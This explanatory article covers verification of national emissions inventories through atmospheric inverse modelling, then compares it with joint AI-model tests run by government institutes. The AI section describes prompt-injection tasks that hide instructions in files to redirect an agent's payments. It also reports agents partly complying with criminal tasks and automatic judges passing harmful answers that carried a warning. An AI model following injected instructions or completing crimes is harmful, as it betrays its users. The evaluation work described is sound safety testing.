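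UN reviewers cannot examine the inventory that the environmental group released, because the government never submitted it. The UNFCCC's tables therefore also have no American figures for any year. The UNFCCC calculates that emissions from developed and formerly communist countries fell by 31% between 1990 and 2024. Including the United States would make the fall smaller, because its emissions have declined much less since 1990 than those of Europe and the former Soviet Union.

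### Whether following the rules makes a report true

Critics object that reviewers check whether a country followed the method, and that a country can follow it perfectly and still report the wrong emissions. Glen Peters, who has long studied emissions trends at a Norwegian climate research centre, said of most countries' reports, "I would not put much value, if any, on the submissions." World Energy Data, which quotes him, attributes the problem partly to looser rules for developing countries and partly to outdated or incomplete data.

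The objection is sound where the inputs are poor. Suppose a gas company loses 2% of its gas through leaks, but the inventory uses a factor of 0.5%, so the reported leaks are a quarter of the real ones. Reviewers would still find little to criticize if the country took the factor from an accepted source, multiplied it by the right volume of gas and documented the calculation.

Checking a country's method can also reveal errors in its emissions figures. A country that omits its landfills, counts its diesel twice or multiplies by the wrong unit departs from the method and gets the total wrong. Reviewers can find such mistakes from the documents, and correcting them brings the total closer to actual emissions. This works best for carbon dioxide from fuel, where good sales statistics and the fuel's carbon content leave little room for error. Estimates for methane leaks and forests can be far off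 even when a country has answered every question from the reviewers.

The Paris Agreement weakens this check for some countries by letting their governments report less detail, which leaves reviewers with fewer figures to compare. Reviewers under the Kyoto Protocol, unlike those under Paris, could penalize a country for an unsupported estimate, but they too relied on what its officials sent them. Reviewers who doubt the leakage factor can ask for surveys of the pipelines, but they do not take measurements themselves.

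## Checking reported emissions against measurements of the air

A gas that leaks from a factory mixes into the air, and a station hundreds of kilometres downwind can measure it regardless of what the factory reported. To estimate emissions from the measured concentrations, scientists need a model of how the air moved. They call this procedure inverse modelling.

### From concentrations back to emissions

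Meixner, Wagenhäuser and colleagues, in *Characterization of German SF6 Emissions*, studied sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), an insulating gas that warms the climate about 24,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. They worked in four steps:

1. *Stations measure the air.* The study used 22 sites across Europe. At one near Frankfurt, 82% of the readings lay close to the background level, and the other 18% rose above it because the wind had brought extra gas.
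2. *A transport model traces the air back.* For every site and hour, a computer releases 20,000 imaginary particles and follows them backwards through the recorded weather for up to 30 days. This gives a "footprint", a map of how much a tonne of gas emitted in each place would have raised the reading.
3. *The scientists supply a first guess* of the emissions in each place.
4. *The computer adjusts the guess* until the concentrations it implies fit the measured ones well, without moving further from the guess than necessary.

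The fourth step means finding the emissions that make a *cost function* as small as possible. A common form is

J(x) = (x − x₀)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − x₀) + (y − Hx)ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − Hx)

Here *x* is the list of emissions to estimate, x₀ the first guess, *y* the measured rises above the background and *H* the footprints, so *Hx* gives the rises that the emissions *x* would have caused. The first term grows as the estimate moves away from the first guess, and the second grows as the predicted rises move away from the measured ones. *B* and *R* hold the uncertainties, which determine how much weight each kind of difference gets. *R* must include errors in the transport model as well as in the instruments. *B* also describes how errors in the first guess are correlated. *Satellite-based emissions estimate indicates progress toward China's methane mitigation goals* (2026), for example, allows correlations over distances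 of up to 350 kilometres and periods of up to 90 days.

With one source and one measurement, the function reduces to

J(x) = (x − x₀)² / u₀² + (y − hx)² / u_y²

Suppose the first guess is 100 tonnes a year, with a standard uncertainty of 50. The footprint shows each tonne raises the station's reading by 0.02 parts per trillion, and the station measures a rise of 1.2 ± 0.4. The measurement alone implies 60 ± 20 tonnes. The cost function is smallest at 66 tonnes, the same kind of weighted mean metrologists use for a reference value. If the first guess had a standard uncertainty of 10 tonnes instead of 50, the answer would be 92.

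The first guess often comes from an inventory, sometimes the one being checked, so the check is only partly independent. Meixner and colleagues took theirs from EDGAR, a global database that, like national inventories, relies on activity data and emission factors. They spread each country's total evenly over its area and gave it an uncertainty of 200%, so that the measurements could easily move the estimate away from it. The final estimate for Germany had an uncertainty of about 18%. In regions that the stations cover poorly, though, an inversion returns something close to its first guess, which a careless reader could mistake for confirmation.

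The stations also need a common calibration, because a small difference in scale can look like an emission. Some of the 22 sites used a scale that differed from the others' by about 0.5%. Clean air contains roughly 11 parts per trillion of SF₆, so without a correction, those sites' readings would always have been about 0.05 parts per trillion too low or too high relative to the others.

### Britain's car air conditioners

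HFC-134a is a coolant that leaks from air conditioners, especially in cars. *Re-Evaluation of the UK's HFC-134a Emissions Inventory Based on Atmospheric Observations* (2016) compares the UK's official figures for 1995 to 2012 with estimates from an inversion of atmospheric measurements. By 2010 the official figure was almost twice the atmospheric estimate, a gap equivalent to 3.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (range 3.2 to 4.3 million).

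The researchers then reviewed the inventory's assumptions with the energy ministry. According to the University of Bristol's *Examination of HFC emissions in the UK leads to Government rethink*, some of them could be wrong, particularly those about how often drivers refilled their car air conditioners. The government commissioned a new inventory for the gas, which brought the two figures closer together.

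Britain had no reason to exaggerate its 2010 emissions, because doing so made its own climate target harder to meet. The overstatement looks like an honest error in a factor, which is a kind of error expert reviewers can easily miss when they work from documents.

Italy's figures for the same gas also improved. *Monitoring the impact of EU F-gas regulation* compares successive editions of the Italian inventory with an inversion based on air measurements from four stations, and finds that the 2024 edition matches the inversion's trend after 2015 better than earlier editions did.

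### One Italian factory and a missing by-product

Another Italian discrepancy, in HFC-23, was much larger. HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Only six factories in Western Europe made HCFC-22 in 2008, so the scientists knew every likely source in advance. According to analytica-world's *Sketchy emission reports revealed by Empa measurements at Jungfraujoch*, they used readings taken from July 2008 to July 2010 at a Swiss mountain station and at Mace Head on the west coast of Ireland. Empa, the Swiss research institute that led the work, reports that their model located all six factories accurately.

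Keller, Brunner and colleagues (2011) estimated in *Evidence for under-reported western European emissions of the potent greenhouse gas HFC-23* that Italy emitted 26 to 56 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, whereas Italy had reported 2.6 tonnes. Empa estimated the unreported amount at 270,000 to 630,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

Chemistry World pointed out at the time that governments rely on companies for such figures. The chemical company Solvay, which ran the Italian plant, said it was investigating the difference and that the plant had an incinerator for HFC-23, according to ChemistryViews. The same article cites a campaign group's estimate that destroying the gas could cost as little as 0.17 euros per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. At that price, destroying all the unreported gas would have cost about 46,000 to 107,000 euros a year.

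The readings could not show why the gas escaped. The incinerator may have worked badly or stood idle, or someone may have knowingly reported a false figure. Publishing the discrepancy did not stop the emissions. In a later BBC report, reposted by LEAP Pakistan, the Swiss scientists said the gas was still entering the atmosphere nine years after they had first detected it.

### A German total that was right for the wrong reasons

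In its official inventory, Germany attributed most of its SF₆ emissions to old soundproof windows. Manufacturers once filled the space between the panes with the gas, and Germany assumed that it escaped when people scrapped the windows after 25 years. In 2020 windows accounted for 82% of the reported 132 tonnes.

| Estimate for 2020 (tonnes of SF₆) | Germany | High-emission region in the south-west |
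|---|---|---|
| Official inventory | 132 | No separate figure |
| EDGAR | 139 | No separate figure |
| First inversion (InTEM) | 112 ± 26 | 59 ± 16 |
| Second inversion (Flexinvert+) | 119 ± 20 | 28 ± 9 |

The official national total lies within the uncertainty of both inversions, so comparing totals alone would not have revealed the problem, which appeared in the map of emissions. Scrapped windows should release gas all over the country, with somewhat more around large cities. Both inversions instead showed emissions concentrated in one part of Baden-Württemberg, where the first inversion placed 37% of Germany's emissions from 2020 to 2023.

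The inventory attributed only about 24 tonnes to all German sources other than windows, less than half of what the first inversion found in this one region. That inversion also left about 53 tonnes for the rest of the country, well short of the 108 tonnes the inventory attributed to windows. Meixner and colleagues concluded that the inventory had overestimated emissions from windows and probably underestimated those from industry, two errors that roughly cancelled out in the total.

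Solvay's factory in the region is the only one in Europe that produces and recycles SF₆. The company reported emissions of 56 kilograms for 2023, according to *Treibhausgas-Leck im Südwesten*, a summary of the case in the newspaper GEA. The inversion's estimate for the region that year was 29 ± 11 tonnes, about 500 times as much.

However, the scientists traced the emissions to a region about 130 kilometres across, not to a specific factory. The two inversions' estimates of the region's 2020 emissions differ by a factor of two, which is more than their combined uncertainties. This may be partly because only the first inversion used the two stations that most often recorded high SF₆ levels, near Frankfurt and in Karlsruhe. When the scientists reran that inversion without these stations, and then without any German ones, the hotspot remained but became harder to locate. The true emissions may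 be higher than the estimate, because the model reproduced fewer than half of the observed pollution events.

The state's environment ministry used the same uncertainty to explain why it had not acted. Andreas Engel, the Frankfurt scientist who led the research, had noticed the hotspot in 2020 and told the ministry in 2023, according to *Treibhausgas-Skandal bei Solvay* in Kontext:Wochenzeitung, which obtained the correspondence. In November 2025 the ministry still maintained that nobody could trace the gas to a particular plant. After press reports, it conceded that only Solvay was a plausible source, according to Obermaier and Stahl's *Staatsanwaltschaft Stuttgart ermittelt zu Treibhausgas-Leck*. The minister, Thekla Walker, admitted that the state should have moved faster. In GEA's *Umweltministerin verteidigt Vorgehen zu Treibhausgas-Leck* (2026), she said the state had struggled to find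 an institute able to measure the gas on site, and might have owed damages for accusing the company without proof.

Under a contract agreed in December 2025, Solvay had to measure its emissions every week and have an outside institute measure them every month. Walker said that preliminary readings from November already showed a fall of 80%, although the plant did not yet meet its limit in every operating state. That limit includes a flow of 15 grams an hour, or about 130 kilograms a year. In September 2026, Spiegelsberger wrote for an environmental campaign group that the company had still not closed all the leaks (*Nach Protest gegen Solvay*, 2026).

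The error in the national inventory came from a missing source and a wrong assumption about windows. It is unresolved whether the company's report of 56 kilograms was also false. By January 2026 prosecutors in Stuttgart were investigating possible air pollution and neglect of supervision, but had not named a suspect. In December 2025 Goethe University Frankfurt's *24,000 times more harmful to the climate than CO2* noted that Germany's climate accounts did not yet include the source. The German Environment Agency, which commissioned the measurements, has since accepted the main finding. Its *F-gases* describes a previously unidentified source of about 30 tonnes a year and other sources that the inventory seems to have overestimated for some time.

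Thirty tonnes of SF₆ is equivalent to about 0.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, only 0.1% of Germany's total emissions. The correction still changes what the government should do, because a leaking factory will keep emitting until someone repairs it. Germany banned SF₆ in windows in 2006, so on the inventory's assumption, emissions from windows would end by about 2031 without further action.

### Six inversions for Ireland

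The newest comparisons come from PARIS, a European research project that ran several inversions on the same measurements for Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Ireland's comparison appears in the Environmental Protection Agency's *Comparison of national emissions inventory with inverse estimates from atmospheric observations* (2026), an annex to the country's official inventory document. The scientists combined two transport models with three ways of adjusting the first guess to produce six inversions. The uncertainties in the table correspond to a confidence level of about 68%.

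| Ireland, 2024 (thousand tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) | Official inventory | Mean of the inversions |
|---|---|---|
| Methane | 19,100 | 17,100 ± 4,500 |
| Nitrous oxide | 5,290 | 6,210 ± 1,480 |
| HFC-227ea | 61 | 13 ± 13 |
| SF₆ | 23 | 26 ± 37 |

The clearest discrepancy is for HFC-227ea, a gas used in fire extinguishers. The official figure exceeds the atmospheric estimate by more than three times the stated uncertainty, and the gap was about as large in each of the previous four years. For SF₆ the two figures agree, but the uncertainty is larger than the estimate, so Ireland could have reported zero or 60 and still have agreed with the measurements.

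Methane is the most important case because Ireland has so many cattle. From 2020 to 2024, the inversions were about 20% below the inventory on average, but the gap was less than twice the stated uncertainty in every year. Five low results in a row don't settle whether the inventory is too high, because they all rely on the same two transport models and share any errors in them. Inversions with one model generally gave lower emissions than those with the other.

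The annex identifies differences that deserve investigation but does not change the official figures. It does not trace any of the differences to a particular incorrect emission factor or missing source.

### Which countries include such checks

Few governments publish these comparisons alongside their inventories. Britain and Switzerland have long run their own measurement programmes, and *Accelerating discovery across scientific disciplines through reproducible workflows with AiiDAlab* (2025) notes that a Swiss inversion system supplies annual methane and nitrous oxide estimates for Switzerland's report to the UNFCCC. When PARIS began, its scientists planned to produce draft annexes for their eight countries. According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, adopting them all would almost quadruple the number of countries with atmospheric estimates in their reports. This implies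 that only two or three countries included such estimates at the time.

Ireland has now published its annex. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the project up to the end of 2025, says that several countries were evaluating whether to use atmospheric estimates in their official reporting. Walter, Manning and colleagues (2026) make clear in *Bridging Science and National GHG Inventories* that the annexes do not change the reporting rules. A government can therefore publish a large discrepancy without having to correct anything, and no rule requires it to make the comparison.

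Cost and geography also limit the method. Europe has 40 to 50 sites that monitor greenhouse gases continuously, and Empa warned after the HFC-23 study that Eastern Europe and East Asia needed more stations. Satellites help by measuring methane from space, as in the Chinese study.

### What the air does not reveal

An inversion estimates how much gas a place emitted, while an inventory lists emissions by activity. If the methane estimate for a farming region with gas pipelines is 20% too high, the concentrations alone do not show whether cattle or pipes are responsible. The PARIS project gives this as a main reason inventory offices make so little use of inversions. Its scientists are trying to distinguish the sources by their isotopes, since methane from different sources contains slightly different proportions of heavy and light atoms.

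The method works best for synthetic gases such as HFC-23 and SF₆, which have no large natural sources and sometimes escape from only a few factories. For methane, scientists first have to estimate how much comes from wetlands. Carbon dioxide, the gas that matters most to the climate, is even harder to check this way because plants absorb and release huge amounts of it.

Scientists can run an inversion within months, whereas inventories can appear up to two years after the emissions they describe. But an inversion blurs short events. Meixner and colleagues estimated emissions as three-month averages, so an afternoon's leak would have been spread over the whole three months.

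### Seven billion tonnes that nobody misreported

The largest gap between national inventories and scientific estimates is in land-use emissions, and it does not come from leaks or faulty reports. LMU's *Scientists highlight mismatch in land-use emissions estimates* (2025) describes a difference between what countries report and what global models calculate of 7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about ten times Germany's total emissions.

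The models that scientists use for global carbon budgets include only the direct effects of human activity, such as clearing or replanting a forest. But under the IPCC convention, countries report everything that happens on managed land. Their totals therefore also include the extra growth that higher carbon dioxide levels and a changing climate cause in managed forests, which the models treat as natural.

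Suppose a managed forest absorbs 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, 2 million because foresters replanted part of it and 3 million because the trees grow faster in air with more carbon dioxide. The country reports a removal of 5 million tonnes and the model shows 2 million, and both are correct because the country's figure counts all the absorption while the model's counts only the part due to replanting.

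Grassi (2023), in *Harmonising land-use flux estimates*, found that countries also treat larger areas of forest as managed than the models do. For 2001 to 2020, the models showed land use releasing an average of 4.3 billion tonnes a year, while the national inventories together showed it absorbing 1.7 billion, a difference of 6 billion. Grassi and his co-authors then subtracted from the global models' figure the absorption that other models attribute to environmental change in managed forests, about 6.4 billion tonnes. This reduced the gap to less than half a billion tonnes. Some disagreements remained, for instance over deforestation, where the models generally show higher emissions than countries report.

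An earlier study, *Reconciling global model estimates and country reporting of anthropogenic forest CO2 sinks* (2018), estimated the gap at about 4 billion tonnes and attributed 3.2 billion of it to the same differences in definition. The two studies used different data and periods, so the rise from 4 to 7 billion tonnes does not by itself show that reporting has become worse.

The difference still matters for climate policy. If scientists use one definition to calculate when the world must reach net zero, and governments use the other to measure their progress, governments could announce that the world had reached net zero while net emissions by the scientists' definition were still 7 billion tonnes a year.

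Atmospheric measurements cannot show which definition is right, because a tree's uptake of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the air whatever made the tree grow. Scientists can still use the measurements to test the reported figures once they apply the countries' definition. *Global greenhouse gas reconciliation 2022* (Deng, Ciais and Liu, 2025) uses a map of managed land to extract from global inversions the changes in carbon that countries are supposed to report. The comparison also covers methane and nitrous oxide.

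Even if expert reviewers examined every national report, the gap of 7 billion tonnes could remain almost unchanged, because each country would be following the agreed convention. To close it, governments and modellers would have to adopt the same definition or publish the adjustment that converts one figure into the other.

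## Joint tests of AI models by government institutes, 2024 to 2026

Like the forest modellers, two teams evaluating AI models can both calculate correctly and still report different figures because they have measured different things. The best-documented examples come from a network of government institutes that has run three joint exercises since 2024.

### The network and its change of name

The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In late 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). *International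 consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the change as a new focus on the science behind evaluations.

The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST, the metrology institute whose certificates American regulators once preferred to all others. The centre hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the centre's aims in the network, which include promoting innovation and countering authoritarian influence. It also states that the centre will continue to advocate American interests there. Britain coordinates the network in 2026.

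### The first exercise

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model that anyone can download from Meta. They used three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the passage does not answer, to see whether the model invents an answer. MMMLU covers fourteen languages. The institutes knew the first two were probably now too easy to distinguish between good models, but they mainly wanted to try out their procedures.

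| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score, %) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight solved problems before each new one and had it reason step by step. After the first scores came in, they exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to their harnesses' length limits and answer-reading code. Harnesses count length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. If the limit is 300 tokens and a correct solution takes 320, the harness cuts off the last line and counts the problem as wrong. Answer-reading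 code that looks for the last number in the text will read "15 apples are left after 2 days" as 2.

After the institutes fixed the fault in the harness, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points. The harness, rather than the model, had caused more than 60% of the errors in Singapore's first result.

### The metrologists' test applied to the scores

Metrologists compare two independent results by dividing the difference between them by its expanded uncertainty:

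E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

A ratio above 1 means that the results disagree by more than their uncertainties allow. The pilot's report, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute published, does not explain what its ± signs mean, so the table gives both possibilities for the British and American scores.

| Benchmark | Difference (points) | Ratio if ± is a standard error | Ratio if ± is already expanded |
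|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 18.8 |

The figures themselves suggest the answer. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score is

u = √(p(1 − p) / n)

GSM8K's usual test set has 1,319 problems. With that number, the standard-error formula gives 0.6 points for the British score and 0.5 for the American one, which match the published values. The ± values are therefore probably standard errors, which makes the agreement between the two institutes' GSM8K results borderline. Their SQuAD2.0 results disagree under either interpretation of the ± values.

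This kind of standard error measures only how much the score might change with another 1,319 problems of the same sort. It leaves out the effects of the prompt wording, the token limit, the harness's method of extracting answers, the model version and the computer used. Singapore published no standard error for its first score, but the same formula would have given 89.9 ± 0.8. The harness fault caused an error nearly eight times that size. In a key comparison, the coordinator would exclude a result whose uncertainty budget left out the largest source of error.

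There is a second problem. The formula for E assumes that the two errors are independent, but both institutes used the same test questions. If the set happened to contain unusually hard problems, it lowered both scores together. That part of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

u(difference)² = u₁² + u₂² − 2r·u₁u₂

Here *r* is the correlation between the errors. If *r* were 0.5, the ratio for GSM8K would rise from 1.0 to 1.4, and the scores would no longer agree.

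A better method is to compare the results question by question. A gap of 1.6 points is about 21 problems. Suppose the model solved 31 problems only in the American test and 10 only in the British one, and got the same result in both on all the others. The standard error of the difference would then be about √(31 + 10), or 6.4 problems, and the gap would be more than three times that. If the numbers were 66 and 45, the gap would be only about twice its standard error. The institutes had the logs needed for this calculation, but their report gives only the totals.

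Even a clear difference between the scores would not show which was more accurate. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight solved problems as examples and scored 0.2 points apart, while the British score was lower than both. The choice of examples may explain the gap, but nobody tested its effect separately. Mistakes in the benchmark's answer key would make all three scores wrong by about the same amount, so comparing them would not reveal the error, just as comparing ozone instruments did not reveal the error they shared.

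### Correcting a result after seeing the others

Singapore revised its score after seeing the other two scores. The rules for key comparisons would not have allowed this, because the cause of the revision lay in its own laboratory. The original score of 89.9 would have stayed in the table, and the institute could have asked for a new comparison.

The institutes had good reasons for proceeding differently. They were looking for faults in their methods, and when they found one, they published the old score beside the new one. But, like a pilot institute's queries about anomalous values, the procedure detects only faults that make a result look odd. If Singapore's harness had lowered its score by one point instead of six, the institutes might never have compared their logs.

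### How instructions moved the reading score

The institutes deliberately used different prompts for SQuAD2.0. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the American team spent additional time refining detailed ones and had the model reason before answering. The results differed by up to 9.4 points.

The scoring rule helps to explain why instructions matter so much. F1 combines *precision*, the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, with *recall*, the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave:

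F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference answer is "stone bridge", a model that replies "stone bridge" gets an F1 score of 1. A model that replies "army crossed at stone bridge" still has a recall of 1, but its precision is two-fifths, so its F1 score is 0.57. Telling the model to answer in as few words as possible would raise its score without making it any better at reading.

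The American prompt differed from the British one in both reasoning and instructions, so the results do not show how much each contributed to the gap. The score of 82.7 estimates what the model can do with help, and the 73.3 estimates what it does without help, so both can be right. The members discussed reporting the full range of scores across prompts, which would at least show readers how much the choice of prompt matters.

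Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, so there was no second score to compare. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The institute had given it examples of reasoning in English for every language, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage.

### Ten languages and one automatic judge

The second exercise, in early 2025, had a multilingual part and a smaller one on cybersecurity. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two freely available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts that asked for help with crime, breaches of privacy or copyright violations, or tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. A response was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm.

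Such responses are harder to score than arithmetic answers. The institutes used a third language model as a judge, and people who knew the language then reviewed the same responses. On average, these reviewers found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

In six of the ten languages, the judge disagreed with the annotators more than 5% of the time, most often in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). In a typical disagreement, the model gave a warning and then the harmful information. The annotators rejected such responses, but the judge accepted many of them because of the warning.

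The result that matters can have a large error even when the rate of disagreement is modest. Japan's institute published a full breakdown for 400 responses from each model.

| Japanese responses (400 per model) | Unacceptable to annotators | Of these, judge rejected | Of these, judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 | 41 | 40 |
| Model 2 | 30 | 11 | 19 |

For Model 2, the judge and the annotators agreed about acceptability in 95% of cases, but the judge missed nearly two-thirds of the unacceptable responses. An institute that relied on the judge alone would have reported that 3% of this model's responses were unacceptable instead of 7.5%, and 10% instead of 20% for Model 1. The judge did not mark any acceptable response as unacceptable in either set, so all its errors made the models look safer.

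The human judgments used as the standard were also uncertain. The Japanese annotators could see which model had written a response and what the judge had decided, which may have influenced them. In one case, an English and a French annotator read responses with much the same content about disabling copyright protection, and only the English annotator thought they were too vague to be useful to an offender. Korea's reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same response again.

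Translation could change what a prompt asked. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds innocent. Canada's annotators judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law, under which the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poems expired in 2016, so a request for the text of *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything. Differences between the English and Cantonese scores would therefore partly reflect differences in translation and law.

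The published results come from a single run in each language, after trial runs in a few languages seemed consistent. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia also ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin on slightly different computing set-ups, which came closest to the practice in metrology, where each institute makes its own measurement.

### Tests of AI agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Singapore led tests of whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information, and Britain led tests of their hacking skills (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

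In the first part, two agents each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, a careless agent could cause damage, for instance by publishing a password along with other text. All the tools were simulated, so no real money or data was at risk.

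The better agent passed about 46% of its tasks on average and the other about 23%. Two language models acted as judges this time. One disagreed with the human annotators in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%. By comparison, the random selection of tasks gives a 46% pass rate on 156 tasks an expanded uncertainty of about 8 points. The choice between a human and an automatic judge could therefore affect the pass rate more than the choice of tasks does.

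Judges sometimes misunderstood the task. One, for example, treated a transfer from stolen accounts as legitimate. Judges also disagreed with the annotators about agents that began a criminal task and then paused to ask a question. The annotators usually counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges accepted it because the agent had not finished the task.

France's institute found the overall pass rate extremely difficult to interpret, because an agent passes the criminal tasks by refusing them and the harmless ones by completing them. One agent did better on the privacy tasks in Farsi than in English, but Canada's institute suspected that this was because it had more trouble following the hidden instructions in Farsi, in which case it would become less safe as its Farsi improved.

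### Prompts, temperature and repeated attempts

For the hacking tests, the British, Australian and EU institutes gave two other models 40 hard tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. The models had ten attempts at each task. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Two versions with extra guidance on reasoning | Intercode success fell from 67.5% to 62.0% and 62.8% for Model E, and from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8% for Model F |
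| Temperature | From 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse above 0.85, and Model F changed little |
| Token limit | From 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no further successes |
| Tools | Removal of one programming tool | Slightly lower success, but up to 120 times as many tokens |

A statistical analysis of all the runs found no significant effect from the prompts or the tools. This does not show that the settings are interchangeable, because Seah and colleagues warn that the uncertainties remained wide, and a five-point drop on Intercode is about three times the gap between the British and American scores on GSM8K.

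Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. At high temperatures Model E tried many more approaches, but on Intercode its average score at 1.15 was 39% lower than at 0.55. Temperature hardly affected Model F, possibly because two other settings excluded unlikely words, so the same temperature did not create the same conditions for both models. The closing summary of the exercise swaps the models and attributes the decline to F. Korea's institute varied the temperature in the fraud and privacy tests and found no significant effect, so a result for one model and benchmark may not apply to another.

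Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did the same on 39. How an institute counts these mixed results can greatly change the score. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success, by the same formula used for the chance of finding at least one tumour in a group of animals. Two institutes could therefore report 20% and 89% from identical logs, if one measured how reliably the model succeeds and the other measured whether it can succeed at all.

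The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Part of the reason is that more attempts average out the model's randomness but do not add any tasks. If the true success rates of the tasks have variance *b*, and the outcome of a single attempt at a task has an average variance *w*, the standard error with *n* tasks and *k* attempts at each is

u = √(b/n + w/(nk))

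With illustrative values of 0.14 for *b*, 0.10 for *w* and 79 tasks, the standard error is 5.5 points for one attempt per task, 4.5 for five and 4.4 for ten. It cannot fall below 4.2 points without more tasks.

Reading the transcripts revealed faults in the tasks that repeating the tests would not have removed. One Intercode task told the agent to open encrypt.txt, but the file was named encrypt.py, and this directly caused four failures in ten attempts. Both models failed another task all ten times, probably because the test computer could not download a required file. Signs of such faults appeared in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Better agents might have worked around most of these faults. But if every institute runs the same faulty task, their scores will all be too low even though they agree.

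### Which institutes ran the models

Agreement between institutes is stronger evidence if each has done its own testing. In November 2026 Adan and colleagues published a study that used the reports on the three exercises to work out who had done what.

| Member | Autumn 2024 | Early 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
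| United States | Led and ran models | Helped with the analysis | Took no part |
| Japan | No role recorded | Co-led and ran its own tests | Translated and annotated |
| Australia | No role recorded | Ran its own tests | Ran models |
| France | No role recorded | Supplied a benchmark | Ran its own tests |
| South Korea | No role recorded | Translated and annotated | Ran its own tests |
| European Union | No role recorded | Helped with the analysis | Ran models |
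| Kenya | No role recorded | Annotated responses | Wrote new tasks |
| Canada | No role recorded | Translated and annotated | Translated and annotated |

Every institute that led all or part of an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, along with the tools they needed, but Singapore ran the tasks. Canada translated, annotated and analysed results, but there is no record of it running a model. Canada is a rich country, so money alone does not explain this division of work. The study does not establish whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles, and the reports may describe the leaders' work in more detail than that of other institutes.

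In much of the later work, members examined results that another institute had produced. This is closer to the expert review of an emissions inventory than to a key comparison. The annotators could catch a judge's mistakes, but a fault in Singapore's harness could have affected the results in every language.

Adan and colleagues also note that the automatic judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member, and Kenya, the only African member, had no control over the scoring tools. They claim that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least influence over the tools, but not that this caused the errors.

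### What the network's documents settle

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, which NIST called a preliminary consensus. The network agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and check transcripts for faults. They should also report each evaluation separately, state uncertainties, make their main findings understandable to non-specialists, and consider different languages and cultures. Settings should suit the purpose, whether that is to measure a model's best or ordinary performance.

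If the institutes had followed this list in 2024, they would probably have found Singapore's fault sooner, and readers would know what each SQuAD2.0 score was meant to measure. Readers might still not know what the ± signs meant, because the list includes reporting uncertainty but does not specify which sources of error to count or whether to give a standard error or a 95% range. UK AISI also records questions the members had not settled, including how much information evaluators should share, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a complete AI system instead of the model alone.

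In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is written for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. It says that evaluators should always score answers by the same criteria and with the same judge, so that the scores are comparable. How strictly they standardize the prompts and settings used to generate the answers depends on their question. They keep a prompt fixed to find out whether it works better on one model than on another. They may adjust the prompts to each model to find out what it is capable of, a process called elicitation, but they should record every change and its effect. Evaluators should also check an automatic judge against human judgements on a representative sample,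 and the Japanese results strongly support this precaution.

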